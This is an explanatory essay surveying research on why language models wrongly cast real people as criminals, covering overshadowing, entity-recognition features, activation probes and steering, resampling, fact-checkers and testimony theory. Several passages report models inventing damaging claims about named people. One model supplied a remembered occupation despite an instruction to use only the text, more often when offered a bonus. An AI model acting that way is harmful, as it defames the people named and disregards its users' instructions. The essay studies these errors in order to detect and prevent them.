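A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned because a similar, more common fact interferes. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing and showed that it occurs even when every statement in the training text is true. In an example from their later work, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

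To measure the effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on made-up sequences of tokens. The facts came in two sets that shared most of their wording but had different answers. One set was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. When the researchers asked for a rarer fact, they counted how often the model gave the common answer, relative to how often it recalled the common facts correctly. This error rate *R* rose with the logarithm of the ratio *P* between the two sets:

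*R* = α log(*P* / *P*c)

Here α and *P*c are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The researchers then fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary language, and the formulas from the first experiment predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8 percent. If the true rate was 50 percent, that would be an error of 4 percentage points.

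The same kind of formula held for relative length, which is the length of the question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rarer fact. "Who reported the fraud against Kim?" has six words, and only "reported" distinguishes it from a question about who committed the fraud, so its relative length is 6. Adding "at the Boston bank in 2019" doubles that to 12. A more detailed question could therefore produce more role errors if the details fit both people equally well. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the extra details might instead help the model find the right event.

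Overshadowing could affect Ravi because most names that appear near "fraud" and "sentenced" probably belong to defendants, while a byline takes up only two or three words of an article. A model might then apply the common pattern, that a name in a crime story is the defendant's, even when the name is the writer's. The fine-tuning tasks included times, places, gender and negation, but not roles. Overshadowing also increased with model size, but the largest models in these experiments had only 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's leading models.

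### Choosing between two similar people

Experiments with pairs of scientists come closer to the problem of naming the wrong person. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Their example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. The answer is Fermi, but the words "special relativity" favour Einstein.

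On 2,925 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, and the worst erred on 3.4 percent of questions. The models therefore have difficulty mostly with recalling the facts from training.

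In most of the errors, the model could recall the relevant facts but didn't apply them when it had to choose. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the deciding fact for each scientist separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, answered both of these simpler questions correctly for 61 percent of the questions it got wrong.

Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The same Claude model erred in 17.4 percent of the questions where the wrong scientist was more famous, and in 34.2 percent of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by links between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, rather than by the person's fame. If the same is true of crime, PMI would be a better guide to the risk than the number of articles that mention Ravi, because how closely his name is tied to crime would matter more.

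In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, an overlapping team (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured these links by having a model describe each scientist in a pair and counting how often it mentioned a keyword that fit both. The keyword appeared far more often for one scientist than for the other, by an average of 34 percentage points in the questions the model had got wrong and 32 points in those it had got right. A lopsided association is therefore not enough to cause an error, because it also has to outweigh the deciding fact. In the questions answered wrongly, the gap was 49 points for awards but only 8 for occupations, the tested attribute closest to a role like "reporter".

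Those figures are correlations, so Tong and colleagues also ran an experiment to test for causation. They further trained three open models on 50 pairs of invented people, with each pair sharing four facts and differing in a fifth. They varied how often the training text linked one of the shared facts to each person, then measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two names. From the lowest to the highest setting, the shift in log-probability per token grew from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3. The largest shift multiplies the ratio between the two names' probabilities by about 1.8 per token.

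The common facts were true of both people, so the change in preference came from frequency. This is the best evidence so far that repetition alone can bias an answer towards a name. It doesn't test roles, though, because neither person in a pair did anything to the other.

Attributes can also spread to people the model has never read about. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tied surnames to an attribute in the training data. If the tie was strong, models tended to give that attribute to people with the surname who were absent from the data. A model might therefore give a convict's role to the convict's relatives, apart from the effect of overlapping names on learning. Shared wording may also contribute, since reports of different trials use many of the same phrases. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that the errors caused by learning new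 facts spread mainly through similar wording.

### A name the model half knows

A misleading association does no harm if the model declines to answer. Developers train chat models to decline when they lack the information, and whether they do so seems to depend partly on whether they recognise the name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how language models recognize entities. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vector into a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. They called a person or thing "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2, they found one feature that was active almost only for known names and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. This held for basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, "Michael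 Jordan" activated the "known" feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" one.

Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Turning up the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also affected recall, because turning it up made the later attention heads that normally extract facts from the name attend to it less.

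In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

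The problem arises when a name is familiar to the model but the model recalls little about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people had written, but it declined to name one by the less well-known Josh Batson. The known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. The familiarity of his name, rather than recall of a paper, had therefore apparently led to the answer. This explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

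A model can be familiar with a name without being able to recall the person's role in a particular event. It could recognise Ravi's name from 400 bylines but be unable to recall his part in any particular trial, and that recognition might still be enough to make it answer. Familiarity alone can't explain why it would then call him the criminal. That role must come from an association or an expectation.

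Newer work shows that known and invented names affect a model's internal state differently. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared the two in the same sentence in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Compared with a generic sentence about a person, the name Tesla added "alternating current" to the model's internal state and Curie added "radioactivity", while invented names added only fragments of the names themselves. Recognition may begin in a model's first few layers, where *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) matches individual people, such as Barack Obama, to single neurons, although it marks many of the matches as unreliable.

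Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three models with the names of 995 public figures and matched invented names as controls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5 percent of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 percent. Some of the invented names may belong to real but obscure people, since the researchers excluded only names of people with some prominence.

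They also tested the models on short passages about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name, asking for each person's occupation, age and country. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned about the celebrity, none of the three models gave the remembered answer under the standard instructions. When the passage didn't mention an occupation, Luna gave the celebrity's in 17 percent of cases, although the instructions told it to use only the text. The other two models never did. Luna's rate was 31 percent for celebrities who had received steady public attention and 7 percent for those who had been in the news for a single month. Its overall rate rose to 29 percent when the prompt offered a bonus for a specific answer.

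A search-based assistant could have the same weakness when an article doesn't name the culprit. 98.6 percent of Luna's unsupported answers about the celebrity matched the record, but a model's memory would be a much worse source on someone who appears in its training data mainly in bylines.

### Who usually does what

A third possibility is that the model expects certain kinds of people to fill certain roles. Kauf and colleagues tested such expectations in five open models, including GPT-2 and BERT, in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022). The models gave impossible events, in which an object acts on a person, a lower probability than possible ones. They also usually gave likely events, such as "The nanny tutored the boy", a higher probability than unlikely ones, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", but less consistently.

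A reporter who commits fraud is unusual but possible, so this sort of knowledge would do little to stop a model from attributing the fraud to Ravi. It can also cause errors when the facts are atypical, as in the earlier example of the lawyer who treated the doctor.

Stereotypes about groups can be far stronger than preferences about nannies and doctors. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used debates in several languages to test which groups models cast in negative roles. On terrorism, models chose Arabs more than 80 percent of the time in 27 of 28 model-language combinations, and 78.5 percent in the other. An even choice among the groups would give 20 percent. Models almost never cast Western groups in the stereotyped role.

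Yet a stereotype doesn't always lead to an expectation of wrongdoing. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gave three models 15 sentences in both Standard American and African American English. The models inferred different personalities, jobs and backgrounds from the dialect, but when asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, they typically answered "unlikely" for 14 or 15 of the 15 sentences in either dialect. The sample is tiny, and a direct question may also produce more cautious answers than a request for a biography would. Neither study asked the models to recall who did what in a real event, so it is unclear how often group stereotypes change a named person's role.

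### Exchanging the names

The three explanations predict different patterns of error. If association is responsible, a model should give the same person the same wrong role in different events. Court reporters, prosecutors and police spokespeople would be most at risk, because their names appear in so many crime stories. If expectation is responsible, the wrong role should depend on the person's job or group, and information that Ravi is a reporter should make a model less likely to call him a criminal. Familiarity should mainly affect how often the model answers.

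Researchers could separate the effects of association and expectation with invented affairs in which one person embezzles money and another reports it. One is an accountant, whom a model would probably expect to be the embezzler, and the other is a gardener. In the training text, Ravi's name would also appear in 400 unrelated crime stories in which he is an innocent neighbour, and Lee's in 400 stories about sport, so that both names are equally familiar. Exchanging the names and the jobs gives four versions of the affair:

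| Embezzler | Person who reported it | Association favours | Expectation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, gardener | Ravi, accountant | Ravi (wrong) | Ravi (wrong) |
| Ravi, gardener | Lee, accountant | Ravi (right) | Lee (wrong) |
| Lee, accountant | Ravi, gardener | Ravi (wrong) | Lee (right) |
| Ravi, accountant | Lee, gardener | Ravi (right) | Ravi (right) |

Each version would need its own copy of the model or its own set of names. If the errors occur only in versions where Lee is the embezzler, the likely cause is association, whereas if they occur only in versions where the gardener is the embezzler, the likely cause is expectation. The experiment should also include pairs of jobs that give no clue about who did what, as in Denning and colleagues' example, "the chef was pushed by the painter". Expectation should have no effect on those pairs, so any remaining bias towards Ravi would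 have to come from his name.

To test the effect of familiarity, the researchers would keep the articles about the affair the same and change only the number of unrelated stories that mention each name, such as 0, 4 or 400, always using the same number for both names. They would need to check that the model recognises a name and isn't just guessing fluently. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) sets a strict standard, crediting a model only for a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the question. If familiarity matters, the model should decline to answer less often as the names become better known, while the split between "Ravi" and "Lee" among its answers stays the same. Suppressing the known-name features should then turn wrong answers into refusals.

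Nobody has run these tests on the systems that made the errors about real people, so any explanation of a particular case is an inference. Martin Bernklau's byline was on reports of many trials, so association fits his case better than expectation does, at least if Copilot had identified him as a journalist. Brian Hood's case fits all three explanations. His name appeared in coverage of the bribery, he was not widely known for anything else, and a finance officer is a plausible person to have paid the bribes.

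## Can role errors be detected and repaired?

Researchers can detect some role errors and repair a few, but mostly under conditions that don't hold when a chatbot misdescribes a real person. When a small open model mixes up facts from its prompt, researchers can sometimes still read the right answer from its activations, and pushing the activations towards that answer can correct the output. A false association learned in training is harder to catch, because the activations look much the same as when the model recalls a true fact, and asking again tends to produce the same mistake. Checking the answer against a source avoids that problem, but automatic checkers have trouble with sentences that use the right words but assign the roles wrongly.

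### The right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one

When a model answers wrongly, it may have lost the information, or it may still have it but fail to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often the second happens. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt so that a model couldn't answer from training.

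Linear probes were trained on 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, to read the right action from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Each run used 200 prompts to fit the probe, 200 to choose the layer and 200 to test the probe.

When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right action about 32 percent of the time on average. That is 19.6 percentage points better than picking one of the eight listed actions at random, which would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The probe found the right action for 65 percent of the errors made by the model OPT-1.3B, but did worse than random picking in the two weakest models.

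A probe could beat the baseline without using the pairs, for instance by detecting which action came last in the list. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer changed with the noun, and the probe beat the baseline by 0.371.

### Disagreement as a warning

Ravulapalli and colleagues turned the probe into an error detector by comparing its reading with the model's answer:

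score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the answer agree, −1 if they don't)

If the probe predicts "Dana" with a confidence of 0.8 and the model also answers "Dana", the score is +0.8. If the model answers "Lee", the score is −0.8, which marks the answer as suspicious. The sign is needed because the probe can be just as confident when its prediction differs from a wrong answer as when it matches a right one. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's own at finding errors.

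The usual measure of a detector is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On this measure, the signed score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 and a check of how often 16 sampled answers agreed by 0.065. Its lead over entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was only 0.025 and could be due to chance. Entropy needs no probe, so the case for using a probe only to detect errors is weak. However, the probe can also suggest the right answer, which entropy can't do.

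### Pushing the model towards the right answer

For the repair, Ravulapalli and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each action over the training prompts. If the model answered *e* and the probe read *c*, they added a push from one average towards the other:

*h*(new) = *h* + 0.5 × ‖*h*‖ × (μ_c − μ_e) / ‖μ_c − μ_e‖

Here μ_c and μ_e are the two averages, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of the model's current vector, so the push is half as long as that vector. There was no push when the probe and the answer agreed. The method never uses the correct answer.

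These prompts had six pairs and a longer distraction, and only the six listed actions counted as possible answers. Every error therefore assigned one noun's action to another noun, much as a one-sided role reversal assigns the culprit's crime to a reporter.

Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average. Random pushes of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the push's direction mattered. But when the probe was wrong, the push could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 questions.

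| Model | Right before | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 323 | 455 | 25 | 752 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 320 | 210 | 115 | 415 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 890 | 55 | 50 | 897 |

The last row is the most relevant to leading models, which presumably make few errors on lists this short. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *r* the share of errors the push repairs and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, the gain is

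gain = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

For a model that is right 98 percent of the time, a push that corrected every error would still lower accuracy if it also made 3 percent of the right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-14B got 98 percent right on the shorter task with eight pairs. It made about four errors in 200 test questions, too few for Ravulapalli and colleagues to say whether the probe could read the right answer when the model answered incorrectly.

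They also tried writing the probe's reading into the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy by 0.205 on average across six models, but lowered it by 0.053 in the most accurate one.

The repair is also fragile. In a second version of the experiment, which used a fixed layer, the push repaired at most 19 percent of the errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, the probe was barely better than the baseline on the model's errors. News reports often replace earlier information in this way, for example when prosecutors charge someone and then drop the charge. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies in which similar pushes failed to correct errors, one on hallucinations and the other on a clinical task, though both used different methods.

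All of this requires access to the model's activations, and the answers were single words in an artificial task. The nouns also never acted on each other, so nobody knows whether the same change to the activations would correct a role error in a sentence like "Lee accused Dana".

### Reading out whole facts

The probe in *Legible Failures* reads one answer to one question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read every fact in a short text without asking the model anything. Take their example "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their method works in three steps:

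1. Word probes examine each token's vector and identify any name, country, job or food in it.
2. A binding measure scores how closely each job, country or food is tied to each name.
3. The method assigns each of them to the name with the highest score, which gives "Greg works as a nurse".

The binding measure builds on the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. For two tokens with vectors *x* and *y*, it is

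*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x*ᵀ *U* *S*² *U*ᵀ *y*

*U* selects 50 directions that carry binding information from the model's 5,120, and *S* gives each one a weight. Swapping these directions between two people's vectors made the model swap their attributes too, so the model uses these directions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories, each containing six facts about two people. In ordinary conditions, the probes recovered all six facts in 55 percent of the stories, compared with 93 percent when the model was asked about each fact.

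The probes were more useful in three settings where the model's answers contradicted the text. The facts they read out were closer to the text than the answers were, which suggests that the model had often represented the text correctly and then answered wrongly. In one of these settings, which involved stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, the probes were also biased, though less than the answers. Stereotypes may therefore affect how a model ties people to attributes in the first place, and a repair based on those ties would inherit the bias.

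The method can't yet be used to determine who accused whom. It might show that Dana and Lee belong together, but its formula gives the same result if *x* and *y* change places, so *d*(Dana, Lee) always equals *d*(Lee, Dana). This symmetry doesn't matter for jobs, since a nurse can be Greg's job but Greg can't be a nurse's job. The measure also had trouble distinguishing the second and third person in texts about three people, and a report on a trial usually names more. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the method to roles. Monitoring the verbalizable workspace wouldn't reveal the roles either, since Dawlah and colleagues found almost no readable role information there.

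### False answers recalled from training

In the experiments so far, the prompt contained the right answer. ChatGPT did not have the answer in its prompt when it described Brian Hood as a convict, and errors of that kind are harder to detect from inside the model.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into two kinds. An associated error comes from a strong link between the name and the wrong answer, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. An unassociated error has no such link, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone who barely appears in its training data. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its answer probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

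Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish errors from correct answers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. The model's own probability for its answer scored 0.49 for associated errors, no better than guessing. They conclude that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it learned about the name, even when the answer is false.

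Calling a court reporter a criminal because his byline appears on crime stories would probably be an associated error, as would calling a whistleblower a criminal because his name appears in coverage of the crime he exposed. If so, probes are worst at catching this kind of error. These mistakes may also be more common for well-known people, since associated errors made up 14 percent of the Llama model's answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1 percent of its answers about the least-viewed.

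Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't apply to their task, because their models had no learned association between the nouns and the actions. A model reading a real article about Hood has both the text and whatever it learned about him in training, and neither study tested that combination.

### Asking the model again

Users and companies without access to a model's activations can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works when the model is guessing, because it may answer that Lee defrauded Kim one time and that Ravi did the next.

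But repeated answers all come from the same weights, so they aren't independent evidence. Suppose a model gives Ravi a probability of 90 percent and Lee 10 percent. Researchers often sample answers at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ravi's probability becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8 percent. The chance that 15 samples in a row name Ravi is then 0.988¹⁵, or about 83 percent. If the model started at 60 percent for Ravi, the chance would be only 0.4 percent. Resampling can therefore show when a model is uncertain, but a model with a strong false association will often give the same wrong answer every time.

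Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used 15 samples at this temperature on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if every sample agreed with the model's original wrong answer. A standard method that measures how much the samples differ scored 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many self-consistent ones.

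Checking answers with a second model helps more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised detection of self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the probes had been trained on a different set of questions.

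In one test, a probe on a large second model alone did better than a probe on the original model. Outsiders could use this approach to check answers from closed systems like ChatGPT with an open model's activations. But the second model was about ten times as large as the first, and no open model is ten times as large as the leading closed ones. Two models may also agree on a false role more often than on a false trivia answer if both were trained on the same few articles about the event.

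### Asking from each person's side

A user can check for role errors by asking several questions about the same event and comparing the answers. For example, the user can ask whom Dana accused, who accused Lee and what Ravi did in the case. If one answer is that Dana accused Lee and another is that Ravi did, the answers conflict unless Lee had more than one accuser.

Nobody seems to have measured how many role reversals this check would catch, but one study used a similar check on the order of events. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), researchers asked two models which of two events came first, then asked again with the events swapped, and kept an answer only if the two replies matched. On one set of sentences, this process found no clear order for 33 percent of the pairs, compared with 7 percent for people. The models' caution explains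 part of that gap, but the result suggests that a strict two-sided check would also discard many true statements.

Because of the reversal curse, the check shouldn't count a missing answer as a contradiction. The check can also miss a one-sided error, because a model that wrongly says Ravi defrauded Kim may also say that Kim's fraudster was Ravi. The conflict appears only if someone asks what Lee did, and a user who doesn't already know about Lee has no reason to ask.

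### Comparing each claim with a source

Checking an answer against a source can reveal an error that the model makes consistently. The checker splits the answer into claims, finds a passage about each one, and decides whether the passage supports the claim.

This often fails because the search misses the passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) includes a test of six versions of a fact-checking system on 39 claims for which the document collection held every needed page. Depending on the version, the search passed all the needed pages to the judging model for only four to seven of the claims. For another 60 claims, the collection lacked at least one needed page, but the systems still gave the right verdict on 21 to 26. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the checker read the evidence, which is a good reason to make it quote the passage.

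Even with the right passage, the checker has to identify who did what. Many systems use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested such models on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Some pairs swap the participants. A BERT model trained for this task scored 0.84 on ordinary pairs but 0.52 on HANS, where guessing scores 0.50. It labeled the second sentence as following from the first in about 95 percent of the HANS pairs, so it would probably accept "Lee accused Dana" as a fair restatement of "Dana accused Lee".

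GPT-4o did much better, scoring 0.82. It is now an old model, and its successors probably do better. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, including who does what to whom. This raised its score on HANS to 0.87 but lowered its score on ordinary pairs from 0.91 to 0.75. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o rejected more statements of every kind, including true ones.

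Checkers based on overall similarity are a poor alternative. Denning and colleagues found that swapping the roles in a sentence changed a model's sentence vector less than switching to the passive did.

Checkers can also mistake an accusation for a fact. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* includes a sentence in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing. An entailment checker and a language model both treated "the girl steals" as a fact, while the human judges marked it as wrong. A checker with this weakness would accept "Lee defrauded Kim" based on an article that reports only that Dana accused Lee of doing so.

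Long sources make checking harder. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in summaries of novels. GPT-5.2 scored 0.785 on texts of about 16,000 tokens and 0.740 on texts of about 100,000, where guessing would score 0.5. MiniCheck-7B, a small model built to check claims against documents, caught only 2 percent of the faulty summaries even at the shorter length.

*LongNovel* counts role reversals as entity errors and gives no separate rate for them. In its results, GPT-5.2 caught 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the errors in the order of events. Role reversals may be closer to the order errors in how hard they are to catch, because both rearrange true content.

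Developers can explicitly tell a checker to look for wrong roles, but stricter instructions can also make it reject good text. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a language model that judges summaries against a checklist. One round of changes, which apparently extended the checks to participant roles, cut the share of sound summaries that passed from 78.4 to 54.9 percent. The round also covered numbers, quantity words and opinions stated as fact, so the role check may account for only part of the drop.

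People still have to review what a checker flags. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI systems in actual use. Of 135 suspected cases in which a note attributed something to the wrong person or source, the review panel verified 28, or 21 percent. That rate was fairly high compared with suspected omissions, of which the panel verified only 6 percent. Wrong attributions are easier to settle because a reviewer can look up the name in the transcript. Even so, reviewers spent time on 107 flags that produced no verified error.

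### Training on both directions

Developers could also try to prevent role errors by changing what a model learns. Most work of this kind targets the reversal curse. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the proposed remedies all expose the model to facts in both directions. In the invented case, the training text would contain both "Dana accused Lee" and "Lee was accused by Dana".

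How much extra text this takes depends on what causes the curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) sets out two possibilities. The model may depend on the order of the words, or it may not have learned that two relations, such as "father" and "son", are inverses. If it hasn't learned the inverse, teaching it on some facts should help with others. If it depends on word order, developers may have to write out every fact both ways. Berglund and colleagues' results point towards having to write out every fact, since training GPT-3 on other facts in both orders didn't help. Wang and Sun's architecture learned reversal without the extra text, but it isn't ready for ordinary prose.

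The rewriting itself can introduce errors. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. Even "A is the same as B" can change its meaning when A and B are swapped, for example when A is mental illness and B is physical illness. For accusations, the rewriter has to change the verb as well as the order of the names. If a model rewrote a million accusations and swapped the roles in 0.5 percent of them, it would add 5,000 false accusations to the training text.

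Even perfect rewriting wouldn't fix false associations. It would help a model recall that Lee's accuser was Dana, but it would also put Dana's name next to the accusation twice as often. Ravi appears in the articles only as a byline, so there is no accusation to reverse, and new sentences would have to state his actual role, such as "Ravi covered the trial for a newspaper". Nobody seems to have tested whether reversed sentences or new ones like these reduce role reversal errors, as opposed to failures to recall a name.

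### Declining to answer

If a model's errors can't be corrected, it could still learn to decline the questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and to keep its correct answers to others. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33 percent when it was trained and tested on associated errors. The associated errors had too little in common for the model to learn a general rule from them.

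The first version of the training also had a major drawback, because the model refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly and only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors. The table applies these rates to all 12,293 questions in the study, assuming they would hold for the full set.

| Original answer | Questions | Refused after training | Still answered |
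|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 1,034 | 2,472 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 394 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 6,052 | 1,329 |

If refusal training left the remaining answers unchanged, it would remove most of the blind guesses but leave most of the confident mistakes about familiar names. Accuracy among the remaining answers would rise from 29 to 51 percent, but the share of errors that come from false associations would also rise, from 16 to 43 percent.

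Blocking a name removes the need to detect role errors, but it also hides the true account, as Hood's case showed. Under a narrower rule, the model would not assign someone a role in a crime unless it could quote a passage that supports the claim. This would leave most other questions unaffected, but it would depend on checkers that can tell an accuser from the accused and an accusation from a fact. It would also sometimes withhold a true statement because the search missed the right page.

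## How far can a model's word about a person be trusted?

A language model's statement about someone's part in a crime can help a reader decide where to look for evidence, but it isn't reliable enough to repeat without a source. The model did not see the event and faces no consequences if it is wrong. Human witnesses also mistake bystanders for culprits, in some experiments quite often, but a court can cross-examine them and look for other witnesses. A model can't be cross-examined, and a second answer from the same model adds very little evidence.

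### What makes a witness credible

Suppose Dana testifies that Lee defrauded Kim. A court would want to know whether Dana had access to the event, for example by seeing the accounts, and whether she is sincere. It would also want to know whether she is competent, in the sense that she can remember what happened and tell Lee apart from the other people in the office, and whether she is accountable, in the sense that she would face consequences for lying.

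A model has access only to text about the fraud. When it recalls the case from training, neither the model nor the reader can look up which text the answer came from. When someone supplies an article, the model's information is still second-hand, but the reader can read the same article.

Sincerity is harder to apply to a model. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to harm Brian Hood. But a sincere witness also admits when they don't know something. Whether a model does this depends on its training and, as Wang and Song found, can also depend on whether the prompt offers a bonus for a specific answer.

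Models do best on competence, at least when the prompt contains short sentences. In that setting, the larger Gemma model almost always named the right person. No one has published how often models get roles right when they recall them from training.

Nobody can punish a model for a false answer. Some courts have begun to let people hold the companies that develop models responsible, which gives those companies a reason to reduce errors but doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular answer is true.

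### Is it testimony at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output counts as testimony. This matters in practice because people judge a speaker by whether they are trustworthy and an instrument by how it was tested.

The argument for treating a model's word as testimony starts from what people already do. Miranda Fricker, drawing on Edward Craig, distinguished informants, whose word we engage with, from mere sources of information such as thermometers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people treat AI systems as informants when they ask about facts or want something analysed, and that it is inconsistent to dismiss only what the systems report about their own inner states. People do argue with chatbots as they would with an informant, but that doesn't show they are right to treat them as one. A voter who believed what ChatGPT said about Hood would have made the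 mistake of treating it as an informant.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do. AI systems can pass on knowledge, but in a different way, so on this view they don't assert anything. A reader could still learn from a chatbot that Hood exposed the bribery. Philosophers who think that AI can assert things stress how the audience gets knowledge from a computer's words. The obvious reply is that assertion is something a speaker does, and their point is about the listener.

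The same paper distinguishes this dispute from an older one about listeners. Reductionists think a listener needs independent grounds for believing testimony, while antireductionists think a listener may presume it to be true unless there is a reason for doubt. The two views lead to much the same conclusion about role claims. A reductionist would ask for a track record on roles, and no one has published one. An antireductionist would give up the presumption because there are specific reasons for doubt, such as the answers about Hood and Martin Bernklau.

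Some lawyers prefer to think of the model as an instrument. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, argues that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion. This view usefully shifts attention from how fluent an answer is to how reliable the system is. But a model is harder to calibrate than an instrument such as a thermometer, which measures one quantity and can be checked against known temperatures. A model can produce sentences about anyone, and good scores on questions about capital cities don't show that it is reliable on questions about who accused whom.

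The label may matter less than two conditions, reference and causation, which Šekrst (2026) takes from the theory of testimony in *Who Put the I in AI?* Roughly, a statement is evidence for something only if it is about that thing and was partly caused by it. Šekrst applies these conditions to what models say about their own minds, and traces their usual denial of consciousness to the small set of example dialogues used late in training. The stock wording of that denial was almost absent from the far larger body of text used earlier. A model would therefore produce the denial whether or not it was true.

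The two conditions also apply to statements about other people. ChatGPT's answers about Hood referred to him, and his actions were among their causes, since journalists wrote about what he did and OpenAI trained the model on a great deal of text. But someone else had pleaded guilty, not Hood. If the model answered from an association between Hood's name and the crime, it would probably have given the same answer whoever had paid the bribes. Even a correct answer produced that way would be poor evidence, because it would be correct by luck.

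### Human witnesses misplace roles too

Mistaken eyewitness identifications helped convict 190 of the first 250 people (76 percent) whom DNA evidence later cleared in the United States, according to *Blame Conformity* (Thorley, 2015).

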